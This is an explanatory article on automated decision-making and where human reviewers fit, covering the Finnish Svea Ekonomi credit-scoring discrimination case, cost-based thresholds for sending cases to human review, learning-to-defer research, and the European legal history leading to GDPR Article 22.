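# Automated decisions at scale: AI systems that decide and act without human review, and the rules that govern them

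## What an automated decision is, and where a person can review it

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or a case that software produces by applying a rule or a model to data. Lenders use such software to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies use it to work out benefits, and employers use it to sort job applicants. The software may run on advanced artificial intelligence or on a few fixed rules. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers both kinds. A decision is solely automated when no person has meaningfully weighed the outcome before it takes effect. European law has long restricted solely automated decisions with serious consequences for people.

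### One refused loan

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, describes the refusal from start to finish.

The company drew its data from its own customer records, the national register of payment defaults, and a score it bought from an outside firm. Neither the customer records nor the register showed any default by the applicant. Nobody looked at his income, and the application form had no question about it.

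The scoring system had no payment history for the applicant, so it used where he lived, his sex, his age and his mother tongue. It calculated from population data what share of each group had a poor credit record and awarded points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women because they default more often, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers.

The applicant fell short of Svea's cut-off, though he would have met it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The resulting action was to withhold the credit. In other settings the action is more drastic, such as freezing a bank account or stopping a benefit.

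The last steps, notice and appeal, barely existed in this case. When the man asked for reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give any. Later it cited the outside score, and agreed that such a score could differ considerably from the applicant's own profile. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the national equality tribunal. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, gives the date of the decision as 21 March 2018. The company announced that it would appeal but never did.

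European consumer credit law now covers those last two steps. Directive (EU) 2023/2225 entitles a consumer whose credit check involved automated processing to an explanation, a chance to give their own view, and a review by a person. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) lists the directive as applying from 20 November 2026.

The system worked as its designers intended. The fault was in the choice of factors, which people made before the applicant opened the web page.

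### Advising, deciding and acting

The outside firm's score was advice, Svea's cut-off turned it into a decision, and withholding the credit carried out that decision. An organisation can automate any one of these steps and leave the others to staff, though people often call all of them "automation". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) makes it a working rule to distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and not to treat permission to read data as permission to act on it.

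A person's chance to intervene depends on whether the software only advises, makes the decision, or also carries it out. Software that only advises needs someone to act on its advice. If the software decides and a separate step carries out the decision, someone could stop it in between. Nobody can do that when the system decides and acts at the same instant.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives workplace examples of a system that advises and one that decides and acts. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the record and decides whether to issue a warning. In the second, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the rate of pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the figure. The regulator does not treat some automatic outcomes as automated decisions. For example, when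 a shop chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, the shop has made the decision and the till only applies it.

A system meant only to advise can end up effectively making decisions, even if its software never changes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data handling by EU institutions, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This does not prove that they deferred to it, since they may have reached the same view from the file. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, is a recognised problem. The paper recommends that where staff rely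 heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation treat the system as though it were deciding alone.

A popular remedy is to have software advise and a person decide. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), argues that software should do no more than advise on some problems, including justice, because these decisions call for ethical and social judgement as well as an estimate of likelihoods. The remedy works only if the person receiving the advice exercises that judgement.

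### Where a person can stand

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human reviewers by what happens when the reviewer does nothing. A reviewer is a "gate" if the process cannot produce an outcome without them, and a "switch" if the process runs anyway and they can only interrupt or alter it. They illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. This is a small step on the scale, but if the reviewer is absent, no case goes through at the first level and every case goes through at the second.

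**Approving each case beforehand** lets a reviewer prevent a wrong outcome before it affects the person concerned. It also adds delay and labour to every case, so many organisations send a person only the cases above a review threshold, a set level of uncertainty, stake or risk. Requiring approval doesn't guarantee a careful review. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful only if the reviewer considers the relevant data, understands the system's limits and has the authority to change the result. A gate alone would probably not have changed the outcome for the Finnish applicant, because a loan officer looking at a low score and a file with no income in it would have had little to weigh against the score.

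**Watching and intervening.** Someone who monitors decisions as they happen can prevent the errors they notice in time, but some decisions happen too fast for that. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, where no human could correct the manoeuvre while it is under way. Some decisions also cause harm immediately. The EDPS describes systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer may assess a suspect and release them, but the arrest has already happened.

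A person can review a sample of automated decisions after they have taken effect. The reviewer cannot stop those decisions, but can get the organisation to adjust or retrain the system to prevent more like them. The organisation can also reopen cases and compensate the people already affected. If it instead holds back a day's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, the reviewer can still stop any of them. The ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful human involvement in the decisions as a whole, because no one has looked at the unchecked ones.

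A checker can compare cases, which is one advantage over a person who approves each decision before it takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system in which one module transcribes what applicants say and another evaluates them. The transcription module makes more errors for certain applicants. A reviewer handling a single applicant can ignore the machine's evaluation and make their own. Staff who oversee the whole system can switch the evaluation off, and those responsible for compliance can also propose a fix.

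**Hearing appeals.** An appeal body reviews only the cases of people who complain, and only after the harm has occurred. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits in real time, with a human looking at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO still classes that as a decision without meaningful human involvement. Appeals can restore money or correct a record, and an appeal body with enough power can forbid the method for everyone. The Finnish tribunal did so, but its ruling came too late for the applicant to get his credit in July 2015.

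Baum and Laux add the person who sets limits on the system in advance and revises them based on how it behaves. This person influences every case without reviewing any of them. The ICO does not count designing a system as involvement in its decisions.

No single point for human review suits every use. In its checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses.

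### What changes with scale

A loan officer who is prejudiced against rural applicants harms only the ones that officer handles, but a scoring system with the same bias affects every rural applicant it scores. An organisation that replaces many officers with one model therefore exchanges scattered mistakes for correlated errors, which are mistakes that occur together because they share a cause.

Suppose a lender decides 1,000 applications a day, and a fault causes it to wrongly refuse one in fifty, or twenty people a day. A checker who reads ten random decisions a day will come across the first wrong refusal after about five days on average, by which time the fault will have affected about a hundred people. If the lender instead waits for the outcome of a complaint that takes as long as the Finnish one, roughly 32 months, the fault will have affected more than 19,000 people.

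Even the checker's five days help only if a wrong refusal looks wrong. The Finnish applicant could see that the company had refused him, but not that a woman with the same details would have passed. Someone would have to compare two cases or examine the scoring method to find that out. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and warned that harm may occur "at a huge scale and very quickly".

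A fault at a shared supplier can affect several organisations. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, outside suppliers had implemented a third of the AI uses that firms reported. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, holds banks responsible for their lending process whether they score applicants themselves or pay someone else to do it.

A ruling against one company also doesn't reliably lead others to fix their systems. After the tribunal's decision, the Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring and urged them to review their procedures. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, carried her statement. Eight years later, FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) reported that some lenders had still not assessed whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law.

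### The case for automating

Organisations automate decisions for good reasons. Pimiä granted that statistical methods and AI often provide a solution that is "workable, quick and inexpensive". The ICO adds that these methods help small firms handle more customers than their staff could, which can bring people better and more competitive offers. Applicants can also benefit from getting an answer in seconds, especially if they are approved.

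Consistency is the stronger argument. Human decision-makers also make mistakes, and two officers may treat the same file differently. Software applies the same criteria to everyone, and the ICO points out that an organisation can audit and improve those criteria. Consistency doesn't help when the criteria are bad, as the Finnish scoring shows, but the same case is good evidence for the benefit of testing. Because the scoring followed fixed rules, the tribunal could establish that the applicant would have got his loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision with only the applicant's sex changed. An organisation could have made that comparison in the software before launch, at little cost, and corrected the fault for all future applicants at once.

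The fair comparison is between the software and the human process it would replace, including that process's errors. The result depends heavily on whether anyone tests the software. If nobody does, the software is still fast, but its consistency is a much weaker reason to use it.

### Generative models and AI agents

The Finnish system could only score credit applicants. A generative model, such as a large language model, produces text or other content and can take on many tasks. An organisation can give it a case file and written instructions and ask for a judgement, without first building a scoring system. The steps from data to appeal remain, though the model may produce a paragraph of reasoning instead of a score. Many uses of these models, such as the ICO's example of summarising a meeting, involve no decision about a person.

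An AI agent is a generative model connected to tools, so it can take a series of actions such as sending payments or changing records. A refund agent might read a complaint, judge it and pay the customer without pausing for a colleague to object. Baum and Laux suggest that such systems may be too fast, opaque and large in scale for people to control by watching them or checking afterwards, but that limits set in advance could still work. A cap on the refund an agent may pay is one such limit. Baum and Laux's argument is based on the structure of the process and is not yet fully developed.

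## Since 1970: choosing which cases a person reviews

The mathematics behind review thresholds began with machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. A machine that rates a character about equally likely to be a 3 or an 8 can guess or leave it to a clerk. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out when the machine should leave a character to the clerk.

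Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a mistake and a smaller penalty, c, to declining to answer. The machine declines whenever the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a yes-or-no question and a c of 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, no if it is below 0.2, and declines in between.

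Chow also showed that an operator can calculate the error rate from the share of cases declined at each threshold, without checking any answers. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.09 declines an extra group of cases, each with roughly a 9.5% chance of error. Adding up the expected errors in all such groups below the operator's threshold gives the expected errors among the answered cases. This works only if the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed they were fully known, which is rarely true in real problems.

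### The threshold formula

Chow's rule puts one fixed price on declining. An organisation that passes cases to staff also has to allow for the staff's own mistakes. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong about a case, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and h the chance that the reviewer errs. Deciding the case automatically costs pL on average. A review costs c, plus hL for the reviewer's mistakes. Review is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than c + hL, and dividing by L gives the rule:

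**Send the case to a person when p > h + c/L.**

With a perfect reviewer and L set to 1, this reduces to Chow's rule. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the same threshold for a junior AI model that can pass work to a senior one, so the reasoning does not depend on the reviewer being human.

The threshold never falls below the reviewer's error rate, h, however much is at stake. If the reviewer is wrong as often as the machine, a review costs money and removes no errors. Protecting a very large claim then requires lowering h, for example by giving the reviewer more time or adding a second reviewer.

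### A day of refund claims

Suppose a company receives 100,000 refund claims a day. An error costs €200, a review costs €4, and reviewers err on 3% of cases. The threshold for review is then an error probability of 0.03 + 4/200, or 0.05. At that threshold, an automatic decision has an expected cost of €10, and so does a review, at €4 plus an expected €6 for the reviewer's possible mistake.

If 8% of claims exceed the threshold, the company must review 8,000 claims a day. At four minutes each, that takes about 533 hours, or about 76 reviewers working seven hours each.

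Now suppose the company has only 30 reviewers, who can handle 3,150 claims a day at four minutes each. It could raise the threshold until only that many claims exceed it. The other 4,850 are decided automatically, although reviewing them would have been cheaper. If the machine's chance of error on them averages 8%, each costs an average of €16 instead of €10 for a review, and the company loses about €29,000 a day by not hiring more reviewers.

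The company could instead keep the threshold and give each claim about 1.6 minutes, which cuts the labour cost per review from €4 to about €1.60. But if rushing raises the reviewers' error rate above roughly 4.2%, the extra mistakes cost more than the company saves. It would not notice those mistakes if it tracked only the number of completed reviews.

Staffing also affects the threshold during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model passes questions to experts through a queue. Each new referral delays the ones behind it, so the decision to refer has to account for that delay. The best threshold therefore depends on the backlog and the time remaining, and the system cannot refer anything while the queue is full. In simulations on medical exam questions, a rule that ignored the queue did much worse when experts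 could not keep up.

Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. Its referral rule lets the reviewer's accuracy change with the number of cases already handled, so h is no longer constant.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

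The formula works only if p is a real frequency. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about 5% of the claims to which it gives a 5% chance of error turn out to be wrong. Calibration alone is not enough to choose cases well. A model that is wrong on 5% of claims and reports a 5% chance of error for every claim is calibrated, but its scores give no reason to review one claim before another.

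Suppose the refund model estimates a 4% chance of error for each of 1,000 claims when the true figure is 10%. The claims all fall below the threshold, so nobody reviews them. Each has an expected loss of €20, and a review would have cost €10, so the company can expect to lose an extra €10,000. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the model estimates 8% when the true figure is 2%, the company spends €10 to review a claim with an expected loss of only €4.

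In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for a reviewer who is always right, a threshold set from the costs is optimal if the model is calibrated, and the expected cost rises with any constant bias, in either direction. One language model they tested estimated its overall accuracy almost correctly, but underestimated its accuracy on one group of loan applications by 38 percentage points. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case.

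To check calibration, an organisation groups past cases by their stated chance of error and compares that figure with the share in each group that proved wrong. This requires correct answers, which mostly come from cases that people reviewed. Saketos and colleagues point out that if the system overestimates the model's reliability at some level of confidence, it accepts every later case at that level without review, so no expert supplies the evidence that would correct the estimate. They propose using a deliberately low estimate of reliability until enough cases have been reviewed.

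### Confident mistakes and random checks

Suppose a large shop changes its receipts, and the model then reads the wrong figure as the total on 2,000 of the day's refund claims. It assigns high confidence to every one. None exceeds the threshold for review, so nobody checks them, and the company loses €200 on each, or €400,000 in a day.

Lowering the threshold slightly would not catch these claims. If the model's estimated chance of error for them is 1%, the threshold would have to fall below 1%, and reviewers would probably then receive a large share of the ordinary claims too.

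Random sampling selects cases regardless of the model's confidence. If reviewers check a random 1% of the 92,000 automatic cases, they examine 920 claims, of which 20 on average come from the faulty batch. The checks cost €3,680 and occupy about nine reviewers for the day. Correcting the 20 errors saves €4,000, barely more than the checks cost. The larger benefit is finding the fault. If claims and checks are spread evenly through the day, the reviewers see a faulty claim about every 21 minutes. By the fifth, a quarter of the batch has gone through, and stopping the rest would save €300,000.

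This depends on reviewers recognising the fault. If they also mistake the wrong figure for the total, they will approve all 20 claims. Small faults are harder to find too. One that affects 20 claims a day would appear in the sample about once every five days.

When a company is short of reviewers, checking some cases means leaving others unchecked. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies this trade-off for payments that software can approve, block or send to an analyst. Deng first proves that scores and past outcomes cannot by themselves establish today's risk, because the same records could exist whether the automated decisions being made now are all right or all wrong. An organisation therefore has to assume some limit on how quickly the risk changes.

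Deng's method automates a range of scores only when random audits support it. The audits must be old enough for the true outcome to be known, and their age counts against them. On historical online payments, with simulated audits and a three-day wait for outcomes, the share of cases that needed a person was lowest at a middling audit rate:

| Share of cases audited at random | Share of all cases a person reviews |
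|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5% the audits gave too little evidence, so more payments stayed with analysts. Above 10% the audits themselves took up the analysts' time. The best rate varied with the dataset and the delay. These rates are far above 1% because Deng's audits have to show that the error rate is below a strict limit, which takes many more cases than noticing that 2,000 claims have gone wrong in the same way.

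### Confidence, money and reversibility

A threshold based only on confidence treats a €20 claim like a €5,000 one. The formula does not, because L is in it. With the same reviewers and the same €4 review, the threshold moves as follows:

| Loss from an error | Send to a person if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| €20 | 23% |
| €200 | 5% |
| €2,000 | 3.2% |
| €5,000 | 3.08% |

A flat 5% threshold sends some small claims to review unnecessarily and approves some large ones that should be reviewed. It sends a €20 claim with a 20% chance of error to a reviewer, at a total cost of €4.60, when approving it without review would cost €4. It approves a €5,000 claim with a 3.5% chance of error, for an expected loss of €175, when a review would reduce that to €154. The cost of review can also vary by case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that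 allows for this.

Counting cases can overstate or understate the money at risk. Among the payments that Deng's method approved automatically, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the cases in European card data, but less than a twentieth of its share of the cases in a set of blockchain transactions. But sorting by value alone would make reviewers spend their time on large claims that the model handles well.

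The value of L depends on whose losses are counted. A wrongly refused refund costs the customer €200 and saves the company €200, so a company that counts only its own money would have no reason to review refusals. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. Even with a perfect reviewer, that ratio would justify sending a post to a person only if the model's decision had more than about a 64% chance of being wrong. Anyone who thinks a wrongly removed post does more harm than the ratio implies would want a lower threshold.

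Whether an error can be reversed also affects L. If the company can undo a wrong refusal for €20 when the customer complains, the threshold for that kind of error rises to 23%. But using €20 as the loss is justified only if someone notices the error and corrects it quickly. A customer who receives too much money may never mention it, and a refund that arrives a year late doesn't help someone who needed the money for that month's rent. For decisions that nobody can undo, such as an arrest, the formula should use the full loss, and the review has to come before the action.

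*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a reviewer must be able to do something about the error. It ranks cases by the chance of error, whether intervention can help, the impact, and the cost of review. On its test data, when 20% of outputs could be reviewed, this ranking and one based on risk alone were nearly tied on exposure to wrong answers. The paper's ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

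Random sampling is a poor way to find ordinary errors. In the refund example, if the probabilities are right and reviewers catch every error, reviewing 920 claims above the threshold would find more than 46 machine errors. Reviewing 920 random claims would normally find far fewer. A sensible system therefore uses the formula to choose most of the cases for review, with losses that reflect the money at stake and how easily the decision can be reversed. It also sends reviewers a small random sample to find errors that its scores miss.

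### Learning to defer

So far h has been a single number, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on a rare, unpigmented form. A rule based on confidence would pass those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

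Learning to defer trains the referral rule on the reviewer's past decisions. Ordinary training with an option to decline applies a fixed penalty for each case the model refers to the reviewer. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the reviewer's loss on the case. The two methods are equivalent if the reviewer is equally accurate on every kind of case.

Madras and colleagues tested this on data about criminal reoffending and patient health, using simulated reviewers who had information the model lacked. In one test, they made the reviewer unreliable for younger defendants. The trained rule sent the reviewer fewer of those cases and more of the older defendants' cases. It was more accurate than the fixed-penalty rule at every rate of referral. The best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone, even though this reviewer was less accurate overall than the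 model.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the referral rule together. They add "defer" to the possible answers and, during training, count it as correct on every example the expert got right. With enough data, the system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding a penalty for each review gives the threshold formula, with an h that varies from case to case.

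Training them together lets the model use its limited capacity on cases where the expert is weak, while a model trained on its own uses some of that capacity on cases the expert already handles well. With only 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for a method that trained two models separately and compared their confidence.

The gain can require many more reviews. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used real people's answers to simulate the expert. Joint training raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.3%, but the system sent 48% of the images to the expert instead of about 21%. The training did not penalize reviews. In the refund example, a 48% review rate would mean 48,000 reviews a day.

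Dividing the work can also make a system less fair than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither, and measured how much more often it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for a simulated reviewer. Dividing the tweets between them by comparing their confidence widened the gap to 45 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. An organisation has to test the combination, because good results for the model and the reviewers separately do not guarantee good results together.

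All of these methods assume that the reviewer behaves the same way whichever cases the rule sends. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against this. It first shows that referral rules tend to refer rare classes disproportionately often. In a set of chest X-rays where one condition made up about 3% of the training images, rules designed to refer 10% of all images referred between 38% and 48% of those showing the condition.

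They then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. A likely explanation is that people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, though Pesenti and colleagues treat this as tentative. The participants were members of the public who received no feedback, so trained staff may behave differently. Still, a company that changes its threshold should measure its reviewers' error rate again, because the new mix of cases may have changed it.

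### Reviewing part of a case

Software can help decide how much human review each case gets. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, in which software scored the mammograms of half of them from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Mammograms in the comparison group got the standard two readings.

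*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, while they detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screenings numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 under standard reading, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial established that this rate was no worse, but not that it was better. It is strong evidence for moving human effort towards risky cases, but because a radiologist still read every mammogram, it does not support removing people from the low-risk ones.

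*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) presents optimal human dispatching, a method that divides the work within a case between an AI model and a person. The model assesses every aspect of the case, and the method then chooses a few aspects for the person to judge. An aspect is worth a person's time if the AI's score leaves much of the human judgement unexplained and the unexplained part helps predict the outcome. If the AI's score is always too generous by the same amount, a simple correction fixes it, so a person does not need to review that aspect.

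The method was tested on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2019 and 2021. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all of the papers on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and GPT-4.1 scored 1,995 of them. A statistical model then used each language model's scores to predict the average mark from human reviewers. For GPT-5-mini, the prediction missed by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale with AI scores alone, 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects, and 0.475 with AI scores plus human judgements on only three aspects. For the other two models, combining AI scores with human judgements on three aspects gave errors within 0.013 of those with human judgements on all ten.

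More obvious ways of choosing did worse. For example, when the person judged the two aspects where the AI was expected to disagree most with humans, the prediction error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than under the optimal rule. The optimal rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. The method's contribution was to identify these aspects, since a fixed checklist of them would have done as well here.

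Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract human judgements from existing reviews, which also supplied the marks they were predicting. When they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' marks, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten gave. They do not claim that judging fewer aspects saves time, since a reviewer has to read the paper before judging any part of it.

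The rule never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of the reviews discussed it and a statistical rule cannot learn the value of something so rare in its data. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation name such aspects in advance and always have a person judge them. They also recommend that people fully review a random share of cases, because the AI's errors on unchecked aspects are likely to be correlated.

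## 1978 to 2018: how Europe came to restrict decisions made by machine alone

A review threshold based on cost lets the organisation choose which cases a person sees. European law limits that choice by restricting decisions made by machine alone. France introduced the restriction in 1978, and a 1995 directive extended it across the European Union. Its current form is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018.

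### France's law of 6 January 1978

France's Senate passed the final text of the law on computing, files and freedoms on 21 December 1977. CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980) dates the law to 6 January 1978 and its publication to the next day. Article 1 of the Senate's text, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), required computing to serve every citizen without harming human identity, human rights, privacy or individual and public freedoms.

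Article 2 covered decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. It barred courts from basing such a decision, even in part, on automated processing that produced a profile of someone's personality. Public bodies and companies could use a profile as long as it was not their only basis, so an official who consulted one alongside the rest of the file stayed within the law.

Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and the reasoning behind automated results that someone used against them.

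*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) reports that only a handful of other countries had similar rules before 1995, including Portugal from 1991 and Spain from 1992.

### The 1995 directive

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a comparable right for the whole Community. It worried that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow", the picture their records give of them, and that people would lose any say in decisions about their own lives.

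In 1992 the Commission added a second worry, now known as automation bias. It wrote that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

The Commission also gave examples. An employer should not reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. A lender could approve loans automatically, but might have staff make a "flesh-and-blood" study of an application before refusing it. The rule did not cover a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the customer has reached a credit limit, since the machine does not assess anyone's personality.

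The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions when the person affected consented. The Commission refused, arguing that a job-seeker and an employer do not bargain as equals, so consent would not protect the job-seeker enough.

Article 15 of the final directive, adopted in October 1995, gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected them, if those decisions rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised, but not for consent. Article 12 added a right to know the logic involved.

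Bygrave called Article 15 a "house of cards" because the right disappeared if any one of its conditions failed. The contract exception also had a gap, since it applied without further safeguards if applicants got what they had asked for. Bygrave imagined a bank's software offering someone a loan while ignoring facts that would have qualified them for a larger one on better terms. The customer might never suspect a fault, and the directive would probably not help them.

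Each country also had to write the directive into its own law, and they did so differently. Belgium banned the decisions the directive covered. Norway, which is outside the EU but follows its data protection rules, allowed them unless the person objected.

### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Its drafters kept the old concerns and added one about the quality of the statistics behind automated decisions. Recital 71, part of the explanatory preamble, calls on organisations to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. Recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation but do not create duties by themselves.

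Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health or reliability. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Bygrave argued of the older article that the label an organisation chooses should not determine whether something is a decision. A "recommendation" can count as one if the organisation is likely to act on it. Software can also make a decision without anyone forming an opinion about the individual, because people decided how the program would respond.

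The word "solely" is harder to interpret. People write every program, so on the strictest reading no decision is solely automated and the rule never applies. Bygrave proposed asking whether anyone had a real influence on the outcome. Under this test, a decision is still solely automated if an employee signs off the result without assessing it.

The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection regulators, took the same view in guidelines it published in draft in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. It wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Like the ICO today, it wanted the reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. It also expected the organisation to record how much humans are involved and at what stage.

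Without this interpretation, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve" 2,000 times a day. But it addresses only part of the concern the Commission raised in 1992. If a reviewer reads the whole file but gives the machine's score too much weight, the decision is probably still not solely automated, because the reviewer considered the case. France's 1978 rule for courts didn't have this gap, because it kept profiles out of the judgment altogether.

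Legal effects are fairly easy to identify. The guidelines' examples include cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit and refusing someone entry to a country. Other effects must be comparably serious to count. The regulators look for decisions that could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about credit, jobs, health services and university places could all qualify.

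The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank within a law firm and funded by the firm and 56 companies, wanted a stricter test for how serious an effect must be. It objected to the draft guidelines' phrase "more than trivial", which does not appear in the final version. It also doubted that refusing to rent someone a bicycle for two hours on holiday was serious enough. It argued that organisations should generally consider the effect on the average person, because judging the effect on each customer would mean collecting more personal data about all of them. That is workable for bicycle rentals, but an average can hide serious harm to a minority, and the guidelines warn that a decision with little effect on most people may greatly affect vulnerable people.

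### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision with serious effects in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The regulators read "necessary" narrowly. The contract exception does not apply if the organisation could achieve the same goal with an effective method that intrudes less on privacy. Greater efficiency is not enough by itself, though the number of cases can make routine human review impractical.

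Consent is now an exception, although the Commission refused to make it one in 1992. The old objection still applies, but Article 7 of the GDPR partly addresses it. Anyone assessing whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service did not need. People can also withdraw consent at any time. A lender that tells applicants to accept automated scoring or go elsewhere would therefore struggle to rely on their consent.

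Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The regulators expect a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards, so their strength depends on what each legislature writes.

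These safeguards can all operate after the decision has taken effect, so in practice two of the three exceptions let an organisation replace prior review with an appeal. Bygrave had presumed that under the 1995 directive people must be able to give their point of view before any final decision, but Article 22 does not require this.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. The GDPR's list covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, not merely because the decision is necessary for a contract. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case.

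These conditions can apply even if an organisation never asks a sensitive question. According to the guidelines, for example, food purchases may reveal someone's state of health. The list of sensitive data omits all four factors that Svea Ekonomi used to score the Finnish loan applicant, which were his sex, age, place of residence and mother tongue, although language can sometimes indicate ethnic origin, which is on the list. He was protected by equality law, but the rule on sensitive data might not have covered him.

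### Is there a right to an explanation?

Three articles require the controller to tell people about decisions under Article 22. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit agency. Article 15 applies when the person asks. All three require the controller to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

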